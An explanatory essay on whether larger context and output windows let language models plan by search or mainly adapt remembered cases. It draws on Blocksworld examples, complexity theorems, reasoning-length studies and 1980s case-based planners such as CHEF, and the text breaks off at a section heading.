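# Do longer context and output windows let language models plan, or only reuse past cases?

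## What the question asks

Language models are programs that continue text. A developer trains a neural network on a large body of writing, and the network can then answer questions, write software or set out the steps of a task. In 2020 the best-known model could handle a few pages at a time. The leading models of 2026 can handle several novels' worth of text, and at least one can also write that much.

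Researchers disagree about what longer context and output windows do for a model that has to produce a plan. Some think a model with enough room can look ahead by writing out possible actions, working out where they lead and choosing among them. Others think a model finds solved problems that resemble the new one and adapts their solutions, as case-based reasoning programs have done since the 1980s, and that extra room only gives it more to adapt.

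### Tokens, passes and windows

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words break into several tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

One run of the network is a forward pass. The network takes in all the tokens so far and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software around the network picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 forward passes. If the tokens of a text are x₁ to xₙ, the model gives the whole text the probability

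P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and the first stage of training adjusts the network so that real text gets a high probability. This is next-token prediction. The formula contains no goal and no later state, which is one reason why people doubt that such a system could plan. It doesn't rule planning out, though. People who plan what they write leave traces of the plan in the text, and predicting that text well may take some representation of where it is heading. Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, in which a whole reply earns a reward if, say, the answer is right or the program runs. Tokens near the start of a reply then get credit for what happens thousands of tokens later.

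The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including what it has written. The output window is the most text it can write in one reply. Many recent models write a reasoning trace for themselves before they answer, and the tokens in this text are called reasoning tokens. They use up the output window just as the answer does, and developers charge for them in the same way. In Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, they can cost more than the answer, according to Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained*.

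Context windows grew first. OpenAI's original GPT model of 2018 had room for 512 tokens, about a page. Google's *Long context* reports that windows later grew from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 or 128,000, and then to 1 million and 2 million with Gemini 1.5 in 2024. It equates 1 million tokens to about eight average-length English novels.

| Model | Year | Context window | Output window |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
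| GPT | 2018 | 512 | no separate limit |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1,024 | no separate limit |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | no separate limit |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 128,000 | 4,096 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 1,048,576 (input) | 8,192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 1,048,576 (input) | 65,536 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 1 million | 128,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | 1,048,576 | up to 1,048,576 |

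The figures for the two older Gemini models come from Google. Those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which divides the window into 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, and those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that Gemini 4 Argon's input, reasoning and answer share one window, so a reply can approach a million tokens only if the prompt is short. The default limit is much lower, at 65,536 tokens, according to the software vendor AI Toolbox (2026).

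Since 2024, the growth has been in output windows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that context lengths were growing thirtyfold a year, but that estimate dates from the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the main commercial models have stayed near a million tokens since, partly because of cost. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens but did not release it because it was too expensive to run. Models can also become incoherent on inputs much shorter than their stated window.

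These sizes matter for planning because they far exceed the length of a plan. GPT-6 Astra could write more in one reply than the first Harry Potter book, which is about 100,000 tokens by Epoch AI's count. A plan for a small problem takes fewer than a hundred tokens, so almost all of the output window is available for reasoning. The dispute is largely about what the model does in that space.

### A planning problem with three blocks

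A planning problem, in the technical sense, consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions holding when it is taken.

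The field's standard toy example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks on a table one at a time, using four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up X | X is on the table; nothing is on X; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; nothing is on X; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; nothing is on Y |
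| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; nothing is on Y | X is on Y; the hand is empty |

The Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, is a problem with three blocks. At the start, C sits on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The problem became well known in the 1970s because programs that dealt with one half of a goal at a time failed on it. Whichever half such a program completes first, it has to undo. If it starts with "B on C", it can move B at once because nothing is on either block, but A is then at the bottom of a tower of three and B has to come off again. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off before it can move B.

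The way through is to clear A and then build from the bottom:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists. A has to move because it must end up on B, B has to move because it must end up on C, and C has to move because it is on top of A. Each move takes two actions, a lift and a release, so the plan needs six. The order is also fixed. C must come off A before A can move, B can move only after C is in its final place, and A must go last because B can't be moved with A on top of it.

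Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for the first international planning competition. One PDDL file defines the actions, and another gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner is a program that takes both files as input and searches systematically for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

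### Three ways to the same six steps

Search means examining several possible action sequences while solving the problem. If a lift and a release together count as one move, the starting state allows three moves: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. A simple search procedure tries all three, then every move that can follow each of them, and so on until it reaches the goal. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements. The search reaches nine of them, including the starting one, within two moves, and none is the goal. It reaches the goal at the third move, along the branch that began with C to the table.

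Lookahead means letting a predicted later state affect the present choice, and search is one form of it. The depth of lookahead is the number of steps predicted. Even looking one move past the opening helps here, because it shows that after putting B onto C, the only legal move is to take B off again. Without that lookahead, putting B onto C looks like the best opening because it achieves half the goal immediately.

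A system can make the same good choice without search if earlier work has determined how good each move is. The goal is two moves away with C on the table, three with C on B, and four with B on C. A system that has stored these numbers, or absorbed them in training, only has to take the move with the lowest one. This is stored lookahead, in which the choice reflects later consequences because training built them in. The stored knowledge can also be a rule. Putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up solves every ordinary Blocksworld problem. Here that rule gives exactly the six steps above, and following it takes no prediction.

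Case reuse starts from an old problem. Suppose a red block sat on a blue one with a green one beside them, and the goal was blue on green and green on red. The solution was to move red to the table, then green onto red, then blue onto green. Someone who remembers this can get the new plan by replacing red with C, blue with A and green with B. Most real cases match less closely. The old problem may have had a fourth block, or a goal that differed in one place, and then the solution needs adapting as well as renaming. Textbooks have printed the Sussman anomaly for decades, often with these same letters, so a language model that gives the right six steps may be repeating a case without adapting it at all.

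A system that searches, a system with stored lookahead and a system that reuses a case can all print the same six lines, so a reader cannot tell from the lines alone which kind of system wrote them. Even a perfect score on a thousand such problems would not show which kind it was if all the problems resembled ones in the training data.

The methods behave differently when the problem changes. Suppose the table has room for only two blocks side by side. A and B already fill it, so C cannot be put on the table, and no plan exists. A search would check the four reachable arrangements, find that none is the goal, and stop. The stored numbers and the remembered case come from a world with a larger table. Applied without a check, they would still produce the old six steps, the second of which would now be illegal. Someone reusing them carefully might notice this and look for a repair, but that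 is already a kind of search.

Planning and reuse mix in other ways too. A chess player may use remembered positions to pick two or three promising moves, then calculate only those. A language model could likewise recall a rough plan from a similar problem and use its reasoning tokens to test it, or carry out a real search in which each step follows a learned pattern. The useful question is how much a given model relies on each process for a given kind of problem.

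### Planning as a result and as a process

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "plan". People use it to mean producing valid plans, and also to mean producing them in a particular way. This ambiguity caused no confusion with classical planners, because programmers wrote their search procedure and any valid plan was a product of that search. A language model's procedure comes from training, so we can't tell from a valid plan alone how the model arrived at it.

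The first sense is common partly because it is easy to measure. A short program can run a plan action by action, test every precondition and compare the final state with the goal, so benchmarks count valid plans. Researchers have to infer the process from the model's internal activations, its reasoning trace, or how its answers change when they alter the problem.

Someone who wants a delivery schedule may need planning only in the first sense, provided that next month's deliveries look like last month's. Planning in the stricter sense means choosing actions by working out where sequences of them lead and comparing the results with a goal. Search counts as planning under this definition, but stored lookahead does not, even when it leads to good choices. How the system produces the schedule starts to matter when similar past cases run out. A system that works out where actions lead then has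 some chance of succeeding, much more than one that depends on old solutions.

The same ambiguity affects the evidence about length. If models with larger windows produce more valid plans, they may be using the space to try out sequences of actions, to take in more past cases, or to adapt one case more carefully.

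## What longer outputs add: more computing steps and room for search

The best-known argument for longer outputs comes from the OpenAI researchers who built o1, the company's first model to write long reasoning traces before answering. One of them, Noam Brown, had earlier built programs that played poker and Diplomacy at expert level. Irpan (2024) recalls a May 2024 talk in which Brown described the power of planning and search in such systems.

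In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview from around o1's release, Brown's main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move, and when it had to move instantly, it was noticeably weaker than the best human players. It used the 30 seconds for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores likely continuations of a game but doesn't work for poker. Brown and Lightman think reasoning in text isn't restricted in this way, because a model can work through problems in very many fields by writing.

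Brown doesn't expect every question to benefit from more thinking. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan won't work it out in two years of thought, but someone solving a Sudoku can go through possibilities and easily recognise the right one. Planning problems are like Sudoku because a short program can check a finished plan, so extra length should help there if it helps anywhere. For it to help, writing must give a model computing steps that it otherwise lacks, and training must teach it to use those steps for search.

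### Why a written token adds computing steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers run in a fixed order. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, the model can make in one pass through the layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and uses all 80 in every pass, whether it is answering a question about a capital city or writing a forty-move plan.

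Within a single pass, results move only upwards through the model's layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the next pass processes along with all the earlier tokens. If a model has L layers and writes T tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps grows from L to roughly T × L. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000, but a model can write thousands of them.

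Suppose a text describes a hundred swaps among five cups and asks for the final order. A model that answers immediately has to combine all hundred swaps within its layers, but one that writes the new order after each swap only has to make one easy update per step. Predicting the result of a sequence of actions is the same kind of task.

### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens on an input of n tokens. Let TIME(t(n)) be the set that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors on the right,

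TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The left side holds because the network can imitate t steps of the machine by writing t tokens, which serve as the machine's memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual construction. The network adds up the machine's recorded movements to find its current position on the tape, then finds the last time the machine was there and reads what it wrote.

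| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
| About log n | Little or nothing more; Merrill and Sabharwal found no problem where this helps |
| About n | Anything that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of five cups |
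| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Finding a route is close to planning, because a plan is a route through a network of states. But in the theorem, the input lists the whole network, whereas a planning problem only describes it, and a few lines of description can define millions of states.

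Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar contrast for school exercises, with numbers taken modulo a prime. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is a length of arithmetic expression for which no transformer within those limits can always give the value directly. But a transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a fixed width can write out the correct working for expressions of any length. They extended the positive result to a broad class of dynamic programming problems, which break down into overlapping subproblems that can be solved in order.

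The negative results assume that the network stores numbers with only about log n bits, and that TC⁰ is smaller than certain larger classes. Most complexity theorists believe the second assumption, but nobody has proved it. Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that even the November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, provides no technique for separating such classes. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results use an idealised form of attention and slight changes to the standard design. The idealised attention may not matter much, since Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if their output length is unlimited.

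A more practical objection is that the negative results concern inputs that grow without bound. A network can combine a hundred cup swaps in pairs, then keep pairing the results, and finish in seven rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) uses similar reasoning to calculate that 80 layers are enough to decide whether a route exists in a graph of up to 2.1 billion points. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that a related limit takes effect only on astronomically large inputs. So the theorems don't show that a current model needs written steps for a problem with ten blocks.

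The positive results show only that suitable settings of the network exist, and training may not find them. Feng and colleagues, however, trained small transformers on their exercises and on two textbook dynamic programming problems. Accuracy was mostly below 60% for direct answers, while models trained on worked steps solved the tasks, including inputs longer than those in training.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging result in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They used an idealised model of learning, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking word positions. Under these conditions, they proved that if a transformer's written steps reliably carry over to traces longer than those in training, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same class as without written steps. The limit disappears if every memory location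 gets its own label and the trace records each change of value in a suitable format. In their experiments, such labels and formats also helped transformers trained from scratch handle longer problems. Whether a model can use a long output window may therefore depend on how it formats its written steps.

### How a trace can carry a search

In the earlier three-block problem, C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C. A model might propose moving B onto C and write the resulting state in its trace, with B on C, C on A, and A on the table. It might then find that this state leads only back to the start. Because the starting state is still in the text, the model can return to it and propose moving C to the table instead.

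A search program proposes moves, writes the resulting states, evaluates them and backtracks. A classical planner's code carries out these operations exactly, but a language model writing them out in a trace predicts each one and can get it wrong. The model may propose an illegal move, write down a state that doesn't follow from the move, or give up on a promising branch. An error in a state carries into every later step that builds on it.

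Earlier methods such as Tree-of-Thoughts spread a search over many queries to a model. Algorithm-of-Thoughts puts the search into a single reply by giving the model examples of written searches to follow. Sel, Huang and colleagues report in *LLMs Can Reason Faster Only If We Let Them* that the resulting solutions are much longer than ordinary step-by-step ones. They combined finetuning with reinforcement learning to shorten them. A long output window makes these written searches possible, but that doesn't establish whether the search determines the answer.

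### How reinforcement learning rewards search

People rarely publish their dead ends, so ordinary text contains few examples of search to imitate. Reinforcement learning can produce it without examples. In a simple version, the model writes several traces for the same problem, and each gets a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With r̄ as the average reward, the developer adjusts the network to increase

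(r − r̄) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … ]

summed over all the traces, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a trace. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, both after going back on a bad first move. The average is 0.25, so every token in those two traces gets a weight of +0.75, including the words that abandoned the bad move. The tokens in the other six get −0.25. Over many problems, backtracking becomes more common if it raises the chance of success and the output window leaves room for it.

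The o1 team saw something like this. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Lightman says that after training with the new method, the model scored higher on mathematics than the team's earlier specialised systems. Its traces also included passages where it identified an error and backtracked, which Lightman had doubted a next-token predictor would ever do. Irpan adds that o1, given enough computing time, could beat the best of many independent attempts by the older GPT-4o, which suggests that the long traces did more than repeat the same guess.

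But the reward depends only on the answer. A trace that adapts the remembered solution to a similar problem gets the same reward as one that searches, so reinforcement learning strengthens whichever method works more often on the training problems. Accuracy that rises with computing time doesn't show which method a model uses either. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* explains how to produce such a curve without a separate search program, by sampling many answers, grouping them by the computation they used and averaging the scores.

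Epoch AI expects longer windows to extend this kind of training to tasks that take weeks or months. Success on such tasks is rare, so the model needs many long attempts before it has anything to learn from. Long attempts also slow the research, because each experiment takes longer to produce a result.

### What a token budget buys

Suppose every state allows four moves, writing and judging a state takes 20 tokens, and no state repeats. For a complete search to depth d, the model then has to write 4 + 4² + … + 4ᵈ states. Each extra level roughly quadruples the total number of tokens.

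| Depth searched completely | States written | Tokens |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 4 | 340 | 6,800 |
| 5 | 1,364 | 27,280 |
| 6 | 5,460 | 109,200 |
| 7 | 21,844 | 436,880 |
| 8 | 87,380 | 1,747,600 |

An output window of 65,536 tokens, the default for Gemini 4 Argon, covers five complete levels. A window of 128,000 tokens covers six, and the maximum of about a million covers seven, so sixteen times as much text adds two moves of lookahead.

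Searches reach some states more than once, and a search that recognises these repeats can skip them. The 13 arrangements of three blocks fit into a few hundred tokens. Ten blocks have 58,941,091 arrangements, and listing each of them once would take more than a thousand times as many tokens as the largest output window holds.

A good heuristic, a rule for judging which moves are worth trying, increases the depth a model can reach much more than extra length does. If it cuts the four moves to two without losing the right one, a model can search ten levels deep with 65,536 tokens and fourteen with a million. If it always picks the right move, 65,536 tokens are enough for a plan of over 3,000 moves, though the model is then no longer searching.

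Splitting the problem helps just as much. An exhaustive search for a twelve-move plan would take about 447 million tokens. If the problem divides into three independent parts of four moves each, three searches of 6,800 tokens are enough. But the split has to be a good one, and the obvious split fails in the three-block problem.

Longer outputs alone therefore add very little search depth. A model that finds long plans by writing out its steps must rely mostly on heuristics and ways of dividing problems, which it has to get from training or from its input. These may be general principles or memories of particular cases.

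### Broad problems and deep problems

If writing out a search were enough, models that do so should have their largest advantage on problems that need many steps. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) tested this with more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each statement comes with a proof that it is true or false, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The program that generated the proofs tried its options depth-first in a fixed order, and the proofs include its dead ends, so a model trained on them learns to write out a search with backtracking.

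Tong and colleagues finetuned two versions of open models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families: one wrote a proof before giving a verdict of true or false, and the other gave the verdict immediately. They trained both versions on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. The groups of statements differed in breadth, the number of distinct statements of a given size, and in depth, the number of proof states before the verdict.

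The proof-writing models, especially the larger ones, usually did better on the broad, fairly shallow groups, but the direct models did better on the narrow groups, including the deepest. The deepest group consisted of pigeonhole statements, which say that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Proofs of these statements can be exponentially long. The direct version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led by as much as 50 percentage points on this group.

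The proof-writing models generally made fewer wrong judgements, but on deep problems they often reached no verdict because they didn't finish a long search, which fits the arithmetic above. The direct models could judge a statement correctly without knowing a proof, perhaps by picking up on regularities in a narrow family. A planner wouldn't have that advantage, because it has to produce the steps. The proof-writing models also sometimes gave the right verdict after an invalid proof.

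A smaller experiment by Tong and colleagues suggests another drawback of length. They trained one-layer transformers to judge whether one symbol follows another in a set of chains. The version that wrote out a chain before answering generalised equally well however many chains there were, while the version that answered directly got worse as their number grew. With longer chains, the advantage reversed. Doubling the network's width let the direct version learn chains twice as long, but the version that wrote out a chain could learn chains only about 1.4 times as long. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for general readers, attributes this to long traces diluting the information needed for the answer.

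The study is good evidence that learning to write out searches doesn't by itself give a model deep lookahead. It is weaker evidence about the leading models of 2026, because the models it tested imitated fixed proofs, whereas o1 and its successors developed their own reasoning traces through reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy against length

When models write their own traces, measured accuracy often rises with trace length up to a point, then falls. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports this pattern in several studies and notes that wrong answers often have longer traces than right ones.

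*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was right 93.3% of the time in its most accurate tenths, which were fairly short, and 44.4% of the time in its longest. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking barely fell and still scored 84.4% on its longest answers, so accuracy evidently doesn't have to drop as answers get longer.

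Such curves don't show that length causes the errors. Harder problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, as *ThinknCheck* (2026) points out about a similar curve for a small model that checks factual claims. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) partly controls for difficulty by comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question. Length made little difference on easy questions, which the model nearly always got right. It also made little difference on the hardest questions, which the model nearly always got wrong, although proponents of search would most want length to help there. Length mattered on questions that the model could solve some of the time, where accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer.

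Researchers can also set the length themselves, as *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) did for questions about what people in a story believe. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT models hardly changed their accuracy, and limiting the length improved open models' results. The best limit on one test was 1,000 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,000 for a 32-billion one. But answering these questions may be closer to recalling the capital of Bhutan than to solving a Sudoku, so we can't learn much about planning from them.

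*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that more computation improved performance overall, but that stopping each trace at its first correct answer would have improved it further, because models often reached the right answer and then abandoned it as they kept reasoning. Knowing when to stop normally requires knowing the answer, but in a formal planning problem a program can check each candidate plan as the model writes it. Planning is therefore one of the few areas where a developer could let a trace run long and still keep the first correct result.

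## The case-based account of what models do

Even with a million tokens of output, a model can search completely only about seven moves ahead, so one that finds longer plans must get most of its guidance from something other than complete search. On the case-based account, that guidance comes from solved problems in its training data. In the 1980s, researchers at Yale built programs that planned from memory, and these programs show in detail what reusing a case involves.

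### Schank on memory

Roger Schank, who led the Yale group, began by asking how people understand stories. He and Robert Abelson proposed that people rely on scripts, which are standard sequences of events such as waiting for a table, sitting down and ordering. Schank and Leake (1989), in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, point out that scripts share no parts, so learning something in one has no effect on another. But someone who has failed to pay a doctor by credit card will expect a dentist to refuse the card too. Schank's theory of dynamic memory (1982) therefore divides events into smaller scenes, such as paying a professional, which many sequences share.

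Failures have a special role in the theory. When an expectation fails, people often recall an earlier failure of the same kind, and comparing the two can suggest an explanation. For this to work, people must store failures in memory in a way that lets a similar problem bring them to mind.

Janet Kolodner, also at Yale, turned the theory into CYRUS, a program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, call it the first system that might count as a case-based reasoner. They describe the method as a cycle of four steps:

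1. Retrieve the stored case or cases most similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse the old solution, either by copying it or by adapting it.
3. Revise the result by testing it and repairing whatever fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with later problems.

General knowledge usually supports the cycle. A physician who recalls a similar patient also knows some anatomy and that a shared hair colour is irrelevant. Aamodt and Plaza also distinguish typical case-based reasoning, which can modify an old solution to suit a new problem, from simpler methods that find the nearest stored example and copy its label. People who say that a language model "just retrieves" often have the simpler methods in mind.

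### How CHEF adapted a recipe

*Case-based Planning* (Hammond, 1986), a doctoral thesis supervised by Schank, describes CHEF, a program that devised Szechwan recipes. A recipe is hard to plan because one sequence of steps has to meet all the goals for ingredients, taste and texture.

Hammond's main example is a request for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli. CHEF searched its library for one recipe that met as many of these goals as possible and found beef with green beans. That recipe met two goals exactly and the third in part, since green beans are also a vegetable. CHEF copied the recipe and replaced the beans with broccoli. It then used stored rules about ingredients to add a step to chop the broccoli and to adjust the cooking time. The draft recipe was to fry the beef with spices and rice wine for one minute, add the broccoli, and fry everything for another three minutes.

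CHEF then ran the draft through a simulator, a set of rules that give the effects of each cooking step. It compared the outcome with the goals for the dish, which included tender beef and crisp broccoli. The beef was tender, but the broccoli was soggy.

CHEF found the cause by working backwards through the same rules. Frying had drawn 4.8 teaspoons of liquid from the beef, and broccoli stays crisp only in a dry pan. The liquid served no goal, but CHEF couldn't simply delete the frying step, because frying made the beef tender and the dish savoury.

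CHEF had about twenty general descriptions of planning failures, each with suggested repairs. The one that fitted here was a side effect that spoils a condition needed at the same time. It came with three repairs: split the step, cook in a way that produces no liquid, or add something that removes the liquid. CHEF looked for a concrete version of each and found one only for splitting the step. The new recipe fries the broccoli alone for three minutes and takes it out, fries the beef for three minutes, then puts the broccoli back for a final half minute.

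CHEF stored the repaired recipe under the goals it met and the problem it avoided. It also linked the failure to the features of the request that had led to it, so a similar request would trigger a warning before CHEF chose a recipe.

Copying the retrieved recipe with a new vegetable would have failed. CHEF succeeded because it predicted the result of the steps, compared it with the goals and evaluated several changes, which is planning in the strict sense. Hammond treats the simulator as a stand-in for real cooking, so one could also call this trial and error, though the trials take place inside the program before any food is cooked.

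### Storing the reasons for a plan

CHEF relied on rules about cooking to repair its plans. In *Case-Based Plan Adaptation*, Muñoz-Avila and Cox name Prodigy/Analogy and PRIAR as the first systems to adapt plans with methods that work in any domain.

Prodigy/Analogy, by Manuela Veloso and Jaime Carbonell, stores the decisions that led to a plan, along with the reasons for making them and for rejecting alternatives. Muñoz-Avila and Cox give the example of a trip by air. The planner had originally tried having the passenger board the plane at a subway station, and had to backtrack because the plane couldn't go there. When Prodigy/Analogy replays these decisions for a new trip, it checks whether a plane is at the station and, if not, skips that option without searching it again. It uses ordinary planning for whatever the old decisions don't cover. It can also combine several cases, interleaving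 their steps where the order matters.

PRIAR, by Subbarao Kambhampati and James Hendler, stores links between the steps of a plan. Each link records that one step, or the starting state, supplies a fact that a later step needs. In the three-block plan, for example, taking C off A supplies the fact that nothing is on A, which must be true before the hand can pick A up. Suppose the new problem has a fourth block, D, on B. The old plan depended on B being clear in the starting state, so that link no longer holds. When a link breaks, PRIAR adds a task, here clearing B, and passes it to a planner. It keeps the parts of the plan whose links still hold and removes steps that no longer serve a purpose.

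Both systems contain a planner that could solve problems without cases. The planner saves work by using the cases to decide which choices to try and which to skip.

### Matching the cycle to a language model

Solved problems in the context window are much more like a case library than a model's training data is, because the text of each case is available when the model runs. The training data contains recipes, programs, proofs and a great many solved Blocksworld problems, but the trained network doesn't keep them as separate records. Training adjusts one shared set of numbers in response to every text. The model can reproduce some passages word for word, but the effect of most passages is spread thinly across those numbers.

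The comparison is loosest for retrieval. CHEF's index shows which recipe the program picked and why. A language model has no such index, and a forward pass may draw on thousands of similar texts at once without selecting any of them. In his 2024 talk slides, discussed below, Kambhampati calls the language-model version of the method "LLM-CBR" and notes that the model generates its case on demand, "stitched" together from what it learned. Such a case may not match any problem that someone has actually solved.

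Adaptation has a more direct counterpart in language models. A model that replaces red, blue and green with C, A and B in an old solution is doing what CHEF did when it replaced the green beans. A long output window also lets the model write out a partly recalled plan, find a step that doesn't fit and change it.

A model can check its plan in writing, though less reliably than CHEF's simulator did. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) cites two studies from his laboratory, both on models that predate o1, in which models did worse when they checked their own answers because they passed some wrong solutions and rejected some correct ones. He recommends an approach he calls LLM-Modulo, in which a model proposes plans and a separate program tests them and reports the errors back.

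Models almost entirely lack the last step of the cycle, retaining the new case. Floyd, Leake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of AI Memory* that language models don't store new information in long-term memory on their own while they reason. Anything a model works out in one session is lost unless other software saves it. The nearest equivalent is for a developer to collect successful traces and train the next version on them, but that happens in batches and changes the whole network instead of adding one case.

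The case-based account is partly an analogy. It treats an unseen process inside the network as retrieval because the results look like those of retrieval. That may be right, but it needs a kind of evidence that nobody needed for CHEF.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati, who had built PRIAR decades earlier, became the best-known critic of the claim that language models plan. He describes what they do as "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. It can therefore produce new combinations, but it isn't guaranteed to reproduce even a solution that appeared many times in its training data.

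Recall from a large enough memory can look like reasoning. Kambhampati's example is the interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it had to work out an answer, but later ones had read it in a list of interview questions. The web holds conclusions as well as basic facts, so a model may appear to have derived a conclusion that it only retrieved. To distinguish retrieval from reasoning, his group replaced the names of the actions and objects in planning problems with unrelated words. The change did not hinder classical planners, but GPT-4's success rate collapsed.

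Kambhampati also distinguishes knowledge of the actions, the usual recipes and past cases from the ability to assemble that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. He thinks models are good at supplying the knowledge and that many claims about their planning confuse these two parts of planning. A wedding plan, for example, can look complete because nobody checks whether the steps would work as written.

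This division explains the beef and broccoli example well. Most people could guess the draft recipe from similar ones, and the difficulty lay in the interaction between the wet beef and the crisp broccoli. The division works less well as a description of what models did at the time. In the talk slides *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) reports marking GPT-4's plans while ignoring preconditions and the facts that actions make false, so that interactions between actions couldn't spoil a plan. About a quarter of the plans still didn't reach the goal, so assembly can't have been the only problem.

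#### Does fine-tuning turn planning into retrieval?

One response to Kambhampati is to train the model further on planning problems. His group fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions, and it then solved 122 of 600 test problems, about 20%. But he argues that a better score wouldn't have changed his conclusion, because he thinks fine-tuning converts a planning task into a memory task, much as practice turns something a person once had to work out into a habit.

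In the slides, Kambhampati makes the point with a parody in which someone generates a trillion Blocksworld problems, has a classical planner solve them all, and fine-tunes GPT-4 on the solutions. He treats this as much the same as putting the solutions into a searchable database.

They could differ a good deal, because during training a network may find a rule that covers all the cases. A network that had learned to clear all the blocks onto the table first would be using stored lookahead, and would not need to retrieve a case even for problems unlike any in its training set.

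One of Kambhampati's own examples also suggests that a model can learn something more general than individual cases. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether a list of conditions on some variables can all hold at once. He thinks a program trained on an enormous number of random examples would more probably learn that satisfiability depends on the ratio of conditions to variables than discover a procedure for solving the problem. That would be a shortcut, as he says, but one based on a general regularity.

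*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) offers some evidence that training can make written reasoning unnecessary. During training, the models' reasoning traces grew, peaked and then shrank. Afterwards, the models kept their performance even without reasoning tokens. This fits Kambhampati's view that slow reasoning becomes fast recall, but it would fit equally well if the models had learned a rule.

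#### Does response time track difficulty?

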